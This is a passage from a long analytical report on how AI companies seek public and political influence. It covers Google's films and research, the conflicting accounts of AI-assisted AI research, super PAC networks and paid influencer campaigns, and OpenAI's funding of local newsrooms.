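The company also has three academic advisers, whom it calls independent: the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, Diane Coyle of Cambridge and Mohamed El-Erian of the Wharton School. All three have careers outside Google, which protects their independence somewhat. But Google describes their role as offering guidance and foresight, and advisers in that role can't make a company publish a study it would rather withhold.

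Google does some of the research itself. Its ATLAS study sorted 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's AI products, from more than 150 countries, by occupation and task. Google calls the study the "most comprehensive look to date" at how people use AI and lets the public explore the results. Like Anthropic's index, the study measures usage, not employment.

### The films

Google announced its film programme, AI on Screen, in April 2025 with Range Media Partners, a talent and production firm that worked on *A Complete Unknown* and *Longlegs*. The two companies planned to commission short films about AI and hoped to develop feature films from them, according to MediaPost's *Google Develops Cutting-Edge Tech Partnership For Moviemaking*. Google lists the programme among its film initiatives in *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*.

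Michael Keaton directed one of the first shorts, *Sweetwater*, in which a man visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother. In another, *Lucid*, a couple try to escape their lives with a device that lets them share a dream. Neither sounds like an advertisement, but a sad or ambiguous story can still make AI seem less threatening because its characters live with the technology instead of fighting it.

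It is less clear how openly Google stated that aim. Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* said the company's "stated aim" was to make people less afraid of AI. But the phrase most often attached to the programme, that it would show AI in a "less nightmarish light", came from the Los Angeles Times, not Google. Ticong (2025), in *Hollywood Meets Silicon Valley With Google’s New AI on Screen Initiative*, described the purpose more neutrally, as examining technology's role in society.

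In a later project, Google was more direct about the kind of films it wanted. Through 100 Zeros, another initiative with Range, it supported a $3.5 million film competition run with XPRIZE, a non-profit that organises prize contests. Google asked for short films and trailers that "envision an optimistic, technology-forward future" and suggested making them with Flow, its own AI tool. A director who accepts an AI on Screen commission may be able to deliver something bleak, but a film about a town where AI has wiped out the office jobs would not fit the competition's brief.

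There is a reasonable case for such films. Hollywood has made many films about murderous machines, a few hopeful ones would hardly outnumber them, and nobody expects fiction to be balanced. But fiction is also useful to a company because audiences don't expect balance and can't check a story as they could check a claim about unemployment. Someone who watches *Sweetwater* because Keaton directed it may not notice who paid for it.

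AI on Screen and 100 Zeros seem to have different purposes, judging by who was in charge of them. Mira Lane, who spoke for AI on Screen, was Google's vice president of technology and society, and Autor's fellowship is named after the same department. 100 Zeros came from the Platforms & Devices team, which includes Android and has an obvious interest in seeing the products it sells on screen.

### Two accounts of AI-assisted research

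The forum's emphasis on gradual adaptation makes most sense if AI improves slowly enough for schools, employers and lawmakers to keep up. That depends partly on whether AI is now speeding up AI research. People in the field use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives in building its successors, from finding bugs for an engineer to designing the next model alone.

In October 2026, Google released the Gemini 4 Argon model with its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google put down to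 more computing power and organisational investment.

Less than seven weeks later, on 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) paraphrases him as describing recursive self-improvement as "a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities". Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, used the milder "significant factor".

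In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited the technique with better models and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI systems were helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop future versions. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people, which is consistent with October's figure of 88 per cent.

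The two accounts had different audiences. Regulators, outside testers and safety researchers read safety reports closely. Google uses its report to assess the model against its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rules on which dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards. Accelerating AI research is one of those abilities, so a finding of no significant speed-up is convenient for Google. But the finding is also a fairly precise claim in a formal document, and Google would look bad if someone disproved it.

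The Financial Times reaches investors and executives, who have more reason to welcome acceleration. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had explained why at a summit at Berkeley, where he said that recursive self-improvement was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web. He also admitted that AI revenues did not yet justify the industry's spending. The prospect of machines that improve themselves might justify building data centres even though current sales don't.

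Both accounts could be true if something changed in the seven weeks between them. This is the simplest of several possible explanations, but Google had released all four models by 18 November and must have been working on the later ones when it published the October report.

A better explanation is that October's claim was about the rate of progress, while November's was about its causes. Suppose a lab's capability index rises by 10 points a year. In the first year, people produce the whole gain. In the second, the easy improvements have run out, so people alone would manage only six points, and AI supplies the other four. The index rises at the same rate, but AI now accounts for 40 per cent of the gain. Google could therefore report steady progress while its chief called AI's help a major factor.

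Faster releases are even easier to explain, because a lab can use AI to test and package several versions of a model more quickly without the best one improving any faster than before.

Google has explained Argon's performance in two ways, neither of them complete. In October, it attributed the model's unusually high score to computing power and organisational investment. In November, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement for a run of models that began with Argon. Both could be true, and he may have been thinking mainly of the later models. But each audience heard the explanation it was likely to prefer, and anyone who read only one would have misunderstood how Google sees its own progress.

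Google could clear this up by publishing its capability index for all four models, with an estimate of how far each would have fallen short without AI's help. It could also let outsiders make the estimate. METR did so at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Even so, METR's estimate gives the public a specific figure to debate, unlike the phrase "major factor".

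## Paid influencers and the super PACs behind them

In spring 2026, a political non-profit called Build American AI paid for posts about AI on Instagram accounts that usually cover family life. The posts did not name the non-profit, whereas Google put its name on its forum and films. Build American AI belongs to the network around Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president fund. Anthropic is the largest known donor to a rival network, Public First. Both networks also spend heavily on elections, and each keeps a different part of its finances private.

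### The influencer campaign

The journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed the campaign in WIRED in May 2026, after the marketing agency SM4 invited her to take part. Several other creators told her they had received similar offers. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces long passages of her article.

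Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to mention China, America and "why beating China is so important". Build American AI supplied sample lines in which the creator would say she had just learned that China was trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and that if it succeeded, it might get personal data from her and her children and "take jobs that should be here in the US". The sample ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

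Many Americans worry that AI will replace them, whichever country builds it. In the script's line about jobs, the threat comes from China, and the remedy is for American companies to build AI faster. A viewer who accepts that has less reason to ask what those companies' products will do to her own job.

The campaign began with creators whose followers were left-leaning women interested in lifestyle and family. According to a briefing document, Build American AI then wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. These audiences would probably have been wary of the same message from a group funded by venture capitalists, and would find it more persuasive from a parent they already follow.

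In early April, one creator told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs. Another said that AI helped her stay organised and that the country should keep building it at home. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. Viewers who noticed the label knew that someone had paid for the post, so the Tech Oversight Project overstated the case when it called such posts "undisclosed". But those viewers might reasonably have assumed that the advertiser was a company selling an app for staying organised.

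Anthropic also makes a version of the argument about China under its own name when it calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips. People who hear it from Anthropic can allow for the company's interest, but the creators' followers had no way to know whose interest to allow for.

### From the donors to the video

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Four people have given nearly all of the roughly $76 million from the network's named donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of election filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025.

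Other totals are much higher. By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pledges may explain part of the difference, since the group had announced a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never arrived. Some of the money may also have gone directly to Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

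Leading the Future set up Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), in autumn 2025 to advertise for federal AI rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of that year, enough for 100 videos at the rate Lorenz reported. Nobody outside the network knows how much of the influencer budget came from this transfer rather than from other donors.

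| Payment | What US law makes public | What the viewer saw |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to Leading the Future | Name, employer, date and amount | Nothing |
| Leading the Future to Build American AI | The amount, in the super PAC's reports | Nothing |
| Other donors to Build American AI | Generally nothing | Nothing |
| Build American AI to SM4 | At most the largest contractors, in a tax return after the year ends | Nothing |
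| SM4 to the creator | No public record of the payment | An advertising label without the payer's name |

Disclosure requirements for paid influencer posts are weak because neither of the two relevant regulators has rules that clearly cover the posts. The Federal Trade Commission expects people to disclose when a company pays them to endorse a product, but it wrote that guidance for commerce, and how far it applies to political messages is unsettled. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, requires sponsors to identify themselves mainly on advertisements about candidates or from political committees, so its rules don't clearly cover a mother whom a non-profit pays to praise American AI without mentioning a candidate.

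The influencer campaign's reporting line is clearer than its funding. SM4 told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists who run Leading the Future. Build American AI is legally separate from Leading the Future, but the campaign apparently answered to a man whose main job was winning elections. The campaign was unlikely to publish an adverse finding because it paid creators to deliver a message, not to investigate.

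Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, see their network as a response to pressure from the other side. They told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down, deprive American workers of its benefits and create a patchwork of regulation, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Well-funded groups do campaign for stricter rules, which explains why the strategists advertise but not why they left their name off the posts.

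### Half a million supporters

Build American AI has also presented itself as a popular movement. It said more than 500,000 people had signed up as "grassroots" advocates, and Leading the Future's leaders later put the number at close to a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reported, using data from Google and Meta, that advertisements asking people to sign up had received 10 million to 12 million views and cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026. If the advertisements produced nearly all of the first 500,000 sign-ups, each one cost a little over a dollar.

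Many charities and campaigns recruit by advertising, and the people on this list seem to be real, but it is less clear what they agreed to. They gave their contact details in response to advertisements about helping to "beat China" and keeping jobs at home. One advertisement included the words "Congress must act now", and another sought support for President Trump's call for a national standard. But the group's template letter to legislators includes the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone who wanted Congress to restrain AI companies could have answered the "Congress must act now" advertisement and ended up on a list that lobbyists cite as support for fewer rules.

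Build American AI's list of members is useful even if few of them do anything. A lobbyist can tell a senator how many people in her state have signed up, which sounds better than naming the venture capitalists who paid for the advertisements. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase used this method earlier with a group called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates and organised local chapters. Many credit OpenAI's Chris Lehane with the wider strategy. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival Public First Action, dismissed Build American AI's list as "vaporware". Counting the members who later attended a meeting or wrote a letter in their own words would be a fairer test of the list than either side's description.

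The network's conduct on X is harder to defend because it involved made-up people, whereas a mailing list exaggerates the enthusiasm of real ones. In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts that posed as independent users. Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had exposed the accounts.

### OpenAI's money and its president's

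OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It says that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It also criticises astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public support.

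A corporate political donation uses money that belongs to all the shareholders, commits the company to a position and appears in filings under the company's name. An executive who donates personally spends his own money and may disagree with his colleagues. But a founder's wealth usually depends on his company's value, so he has much the same financial interest as the company in how governments regulate it.

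Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's statement against Leading the Future's filings, which list the Brockmans and not the company. They can't check gifts to Build American AI in the same way, and accounts of them conflict. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Nathan Leamer, the non-profit's executive director, wrote in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal with Vlasto and Moffat. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network and that Vlasto and Moffat alone make its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

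Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. That would clear OpenAI of making a secret donation, but it would also mean that a senior figure in the network did not distinguish between the company and its president, a distinction OpenAI's statement depends on.

A company can also help a political group without giving it money. Lehane and others advised on setting up Leading the Future, its super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy think he chose Vlasto, and neither organisation denied it when Transformer asked. OpenAI says that the group's founders consulted Lehane in 2025 and that he is not currently involved. Its statement of 1 June did not mention his earlier role.

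The two organisations have since shifted their positions in the same direction. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, after spending millions against one of the act's authors. A separate group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had opposed both bills, so the firm probably did not prompt the change. OpenAI may have influenced the network, or both may have noticed that voters wanted stricter rules.

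Some OpenAI employees doubted the separation and criticised Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. It emerged in July that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

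By then, Brockman had already backed down. Ten days after OpenAI published its statement, he told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". He had no plans to donate more. The public learned this only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributed the decision to pressure from staff. Leading the Future could manage without the second donation, but Brockman's message shows that employees had more influence over this channel than its audience did.

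### The rival network

Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), supports transparency rules for AI developers, export controls on chips and stronger federal safeguards. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The group passes money to three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democratic candidates; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

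Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned this limit, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as election money.

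Anthropic's restriction has a limited effect because money is interchangeable. Suppose a group has $10 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a donor gives it $5 million for education only, the group can spend the gift on education and all $10 million of its own money on elections without breaking the donor's terms. There is no evidence that Public First Action did this deliberately, but the restriction could not have prevented it.

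If the restriction kept all of Anthropic's money out of the super PACs, everything Public First Action gave them came from other donors, whom it has not named. That sum was at least $5.5 million in spring 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined filings in the autumn and found transfers of $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. If none of that was Anthropic's money, unnamed donors had supplied about $24 million.

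Leading the Future's election money is easier to trace. A voter who sees an advertisement from Think Big, its Democratic arm, can use filings to trace the money to Leading the Future, then to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Jobs and Democracy's filings mostly lead to Public First Action, and the money can't be traced further. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, but it declined, as a general policy, to tell Transformer who its donors were. Transformer's criticism deserves some weight because its publisher's funding might lead one to expect it to favour Public First Action's side.

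Some donors are named because they gave directly to the super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and five of his employees gave about $2.2 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. If Brockman's gift is a sign of what OpenAI wants, Amodei's is a stronger sign of what Anthropic wants, because Anthropic also openly funds the same network.

US law bars federal contractors from contributing to super PACs. Transformer questioned a $100,000 gift to Leading the Future from an entity connected to Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold services to the government, so the ban may apply to them too, in which case they deserve less credit for keeping their corporate money out of super PACs.

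Public First Action has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer pointed out the irony that its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was then worth $380 billion. Anthropic has been worth several times that since its share sale. The company argues that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. Both points answer the common charge that it wants rules only its rivals can't afford. But in its July announcement, Anthropic also asks for measures against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. Those measures would directly protect Anthropic's business, whether or not they also helped national security.

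### Campaign advertisements that leave out AI

Both networks have firm views on AI, but their election ads often do not mention it. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah praising Democrat Ben McAdams for standing up to Trump's movement, and another in Texas calling Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported or criticised Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

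The advertisements name their sponsor, as the law requires, but a viewer can't learn anything about AI from names like "Think Big" or "Defending Our Values". She may notice that an unfamiliar group supports a candidate without learning that the group hopes the candidate will vote a certain way on AI. The advertisements are meant to elect friendly legislators or make other legislators cautious. They don't inform the public about AI or improve its opinion of the companies.

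The filings should at least show whom the super PACs paid. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that favours stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the FEC that Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, had concealed who received their money. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported the allegation that more than 90 per cent of their spending went through new Delaware companies with no public presence. If that is right, the filings list those companies but not the firms that made the advertisements or bought the airtime. The FEC would have to decide whether the arrangement broke the law.

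### Spending and results in 2026

Super PACs must report what they spend for or against candidates separately from their other costs. White's tracker and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which has separate pages for *Think Big* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, compile these reports. By early December, the trackers showed the following totals.

| Super PAC | Network | Focus | Spent on candidates |
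|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democrats | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | Supporters of data centres | $2.5 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | Democrats | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values | Public First | Republicans | $7.9 million |

The two networks therefore spent about $64 million on candidates, nearly $38 million of it from Leading the Future's side. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that White's wider count of AI super PACs reached $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits even higher, at more than $180 million, and argued that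 such sums drown out the concerns of ordinary voters.

More than a third of the two networks' spending went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First's spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it.

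After that, the networks grew more careful. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Part of that money came from Building the Future, a super PAC that began advertising in mid-October to help candidates who favour data centres. Graham lost on 3 November to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

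Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The public's dislike of data centres may have hurt Graham more than the advertising helped her, or she may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

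Wins are also weak evidence that the spending worked. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and two were still awaiting theirs, according to CNBC. A super PAC that mostly chooses likely winners will have a good record even if its advertisements change no votes. To estimate the advertisements' effect, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without the spending, but few races closely resemble the one in New York.

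The money may also influence legislators without changing an election result. Leading the Future modelled itself on Lehane's cryptocurrency super PAC, Fairshake, whose 2024 campaigns suggested to other candidates that opposing an industry might hurt them. If a legislator drops a clause on model testing because of what happened to Bores, election results will not show it. Public First, by contrast, promises that no official who supports safeguards will "stand alone". Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, which it can use to reward or threaten members of the new Congress. Sam Altman, though, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

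## AI money for newsrooms

OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC, but it gives openly to newsrooms. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) puts the company's cash gifts to US journalism at $25 million over the past few years. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the non-profit investigative newsroom ProPublica, called OpenAI the field's leading corporate supporter, well ahead of Microsoft and Google. He noted that Anthropic had not yet started giving.

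Donors who worry about the dangers of AI also fund journalism. They have given about $26 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants.

### Checking the $25 million

Much of OpenAI's money for newsrooms passes through two intermediaries. The first, the American Journalism Project, raises money for non-profit local newsrooms. OpenAI first funded it in 2023 (OpenAI, *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*) and renewed the grant in July 2026 (American Journalism Project, *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support*, 2026). The second, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, runs a fellowship programme that OpenAI and Microsoft launched with equal contributions in 2024, according to ProPublica,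 which later joined the programme. OpenAI is paying for the next round alone, and Microsoft has not decided whether to renew (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026).

| OpenAI's commitment | Cash | Credits for OpenAI products |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million | up to $5 million |
| American Journalism Project, 2026 | $5 million | $3 million |
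| Lenfest Institute, 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Lenfest Institute, 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $17.5 million | up to $15.5 million |

Tofel's third route is the People-First AI Fund of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The fund has committed $50 million in each of two rounds. The second round went to 163 non-profits, and its three priorities were journalism, community services and the arts, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Tofel's total is right if about $7.5 million of the fund's money went to newsrooms.

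He wrote that OpenAI had already "distributed" the $25 million, but that figure looks more like the amount promised than the amount paid. The American Journalism Project will receive its second $5 million over two years, and Lenfest has not yet chosen the newsrooms for its next round. Some of the money also pays for the intermediaries' own work, such as building software for newsrooms to share.

Tofel's count also leaves out non-cash support and what he called significant one-off gifts. OpenAI (2026) lists more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for two journalism schools, a grant to New York University for work on ethics and journalism, and support for a training programme that has served over 165 newsrooms outside the United States.

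Even so, OpenAI is a modest funder of local news. Press Forward, a network of 144 funders, has put nearly $600 million into the field since 2023, according to its report *Changing How America Funds Local News* (2026). OpenAI's $25 million is equal to about 4 per cent of that total. The company reportedly paid at least four times its local news funding for TBPN.

### What recipients do with the money

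The grants through the two intermediaries pay mainly for newsrooms to use AI. Under the first deal, the American Journalism Project gave money directly to 31 of its member newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). One member, Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, developed a way to translate articles with AI and human review. Boyle Heights Beat, a Los Angeles newsroom, later used it to publish in more than one language during the city's fires. Four others used AI in fundraising, and their year-end donations rose by 30 per cent, though the American Journalism Project gives no comparison with similar newsrooms that did not use it.

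The 11 newsrooms in Lenfest's program each hire an AI specialist for two years, to work largely on keeping the newsroom in business, according to the Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*. The newsrooms must share what they learn, including the technical details others would need to copy their work. At the Philadelphia Inquirer, the specialist built a chatbot that searches the paper's archive, and two other newsrooms have adapted it. Lenfest refuses to fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing.

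People-First grants have fewer conditions. Recipients may spend the money as they like and may use a competitor's AI products or none at all. Kathy Im, who directs journalism funding at the MacArthur Foundation, argued in *MacArthur expands its commitment to journalism and media* that unrestricted money leaves journalists free to pursue important stories that make no commercial sense. A newsroom could even use a People-First grant to investigate OpenAI. But the OpenAI Foundation describes its grantees as exploring how AI can help communities, which probably discouraged some of the newsrooms most interested in how AI harms communities from applying.

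The product credits look the most like marketing. OpenAI provides computing power instead of cash, and newsrooms that accept the credits build their tools on its models. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500. Its technology chief, Matt Boggie, said he would much rather do that with credits than "on my own dime". Once the credits run out, the Inquirer will have to pay, find another supplier or stop.

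OpenAI's Tom Rubin told Axios that the company sees its local news deals as part of its mission, not as commercial necessities. Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees them as marketing and public relations, which might also weaken support for regulating or taxing AI, but he has no internal document to prove it. The sums are too small to matter much to OpenAI's sales, but they could still buy goodwill.

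### Licences, lawsuits and Axios

In a licensing deal, an AI lab pays a publisher for the right to use its articles. Lenfest's grants, by contrast, give OpenAI no direct access to the newsrooms' archives, as Deck (2024) explained in *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program*.

Licences also create a conflict of interest, because a publisher has to negotiate the renewal with a company its reporters cover. Publishers that sue have the opposite interest. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, and they gain if the public believes the company stole their work. A reader of an article about OpenAI would want to know whether the publisher has a licence deal with the company or is suing it.

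Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, often speaks for the company about its grants. This suggests that OpenAI treats grants, licences and perhaps the lawsuits as parts of one relationship with publishers.

In January 2025, the news company Axios licensed part of its archive to OpenAI, which provided AI tools and agreed to fund four new city newsrooms for three years. Axios called the sum "significant" but did not disclose it. Its co-founder Jim VandeHei said that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI", according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

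*OpenAI funds Axios Local expansion to 14 new markets* (Fischer, 9 December 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay to launch 14 more local editions, after which it will have helped fund 27 of Axios Local's 57 markets. OpenAI supplies only the initial investment, and each edition must then pay for itself, which should limit Axios's dependence on OpenAI if the editions succeed. Axios says its most mature markets are profitable.

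Eight of the 14 new markets are state capitals, where both Axios and OpenAI wanted more coverage. Axios consulted OpenAI on the list but made the final choice. The capitals include Albany and Sacramento, where legislators have written AI laws that OpenAI tried to influence. More reporters there could expose the company's lobbying, and Axios keeps full control of what they cover. But Chris Lehane, the executive who runs that lobbying, spoke for OpenAI about the deal.

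Lehane said he had "zero doubt" that Axios would hold OpenAI to account. A little evidence supports this. Axios was sceptical about the TBPN purchase more than a year into its own deal with OpenAI, and it disclosed that deal, including the licence, at the end of its July article on OpenAI's grants.

### Tofel's case for taking the money

Tofel does not want newsrooms to vet donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that if a newsroom keeps a list of banned donors, people will doubt that it can cover those donors fairly, and it will seem to endorse everyone whose money it takes. ProPublica never received a cheque from the Koch family's interests while he was there, but he would have been happy to accept one. He doesn't object to corporate money in general, because almost all large donors made their fortunes from a corporation.

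Tofel advises newsrooms to take OpenAI's money, though he considers the company their adversary. OpenAI is arguing in court that it may use their work without paying, and he thinks the outcome could decide whether newsrooms survive. He also warns them not to build their budgets on its grants. Facebook was once a significant funder of news, then stopped and went on to choke off news on its platform. In his view, Google largely withdrew after it found publishers ungrateful and saw growing support for regulation, especially in Canada.

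Leading the Future's network spent about as much on one Manhattan primary as OpenAI gave through Lenfest. Tofel uses the comparison to show how little the Lenfest money means to OpenAI, but wrongly attributes the primary spending to OpenAI itself.

Tofel asks recipients to tell their audience when an AI company ultimately paid for a new tool or product, rather than naming only the intermediary. He also asks them to increase their reporting on AI companies in proportion to the money they take, including reporting on how AI affects local communities and jobs.

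Disclosure costs almost nothing, but the reporting is much harder to afford because a grant for an AI engineer can't pay for an investigative reporter. A small newsroom would need a second donor or an unrestricted grant to follow Tofel's advice, and he does not say where the money should come from.

A newsroom could also refuse OpenAI's money without vetting anyone's politics. Many journalists decline gifts from the people they write about, and few readers conclude from this that their coverage of those people is unfair. A rule against grants from any AI company would treat OpenAI and its rivals alike and imply no endorsement of other donors. The drawback is lost funding. In the past year, 170 local newspapers closed or merged, according to Northwestern University figures that Fischer cites, and a struggling newsroom may prefer a compromised grant to none. Tofel, who discloses that both intermediaries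 are occasional consulting clients of his, says newsrooms need the money.

### Influence without instructions

A funder can affect coverage without contacting a reporter, for example if editors fear losing their grant. Lenfest has invited all 11 of its newsrooms to apply again but expects no more than half to return. An editor waiting for the decision may hesitate over a harsh article about OpenAI if she suspects Lenfest might hold it against her, even if it never would.

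Grants also affect what a newsroom spends its time on. A newsroom with an AI engineer and free software will find uses for AI, and its journalists will come to know the technology mainly as a help with translation or archives. No similar programme offers the newsroom a reporter to cover layoffs at the local call centre, so nobody has time to write that story, even if OpenAI does nothing to discourage it.

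An intermediary can hide the source of the money. When ProPublica announced its two Lenfest fellows, it credited funding from Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for the positions, and disclosed that OpenAI and Microsoft supported the programme. But if a later article or tool credited only Lenfest and McGovern, readers would not learn of the AI companies' support. The intermediary also protects newsrooms, because they apply to Lenfest and never have to bargain with OpenAI.

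Tofel names no newsroom that softened or dropped a story because of OpenAI's money, and neither do Fischer or Abu-Fadel in their reports on the grants. Tofel says he has often seen editors keep their independence from funders. Werdmuller (2026), who hired the two fellows when he was ProPublica's technology director, recalled in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* that he never felt pressure to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. He was describing how ProPublica used AI and did not discuss its reporting on AI companies.

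The danger is therefore inferred from incentives, and no case has been documented. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because an editor who quietly passes over a story leaves nothing to document.

### The Tarbell Center and its donors

Tarbell started in 2022. It pays early-career journalists to spend several months covering AI at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge, and it publishes Transformer. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

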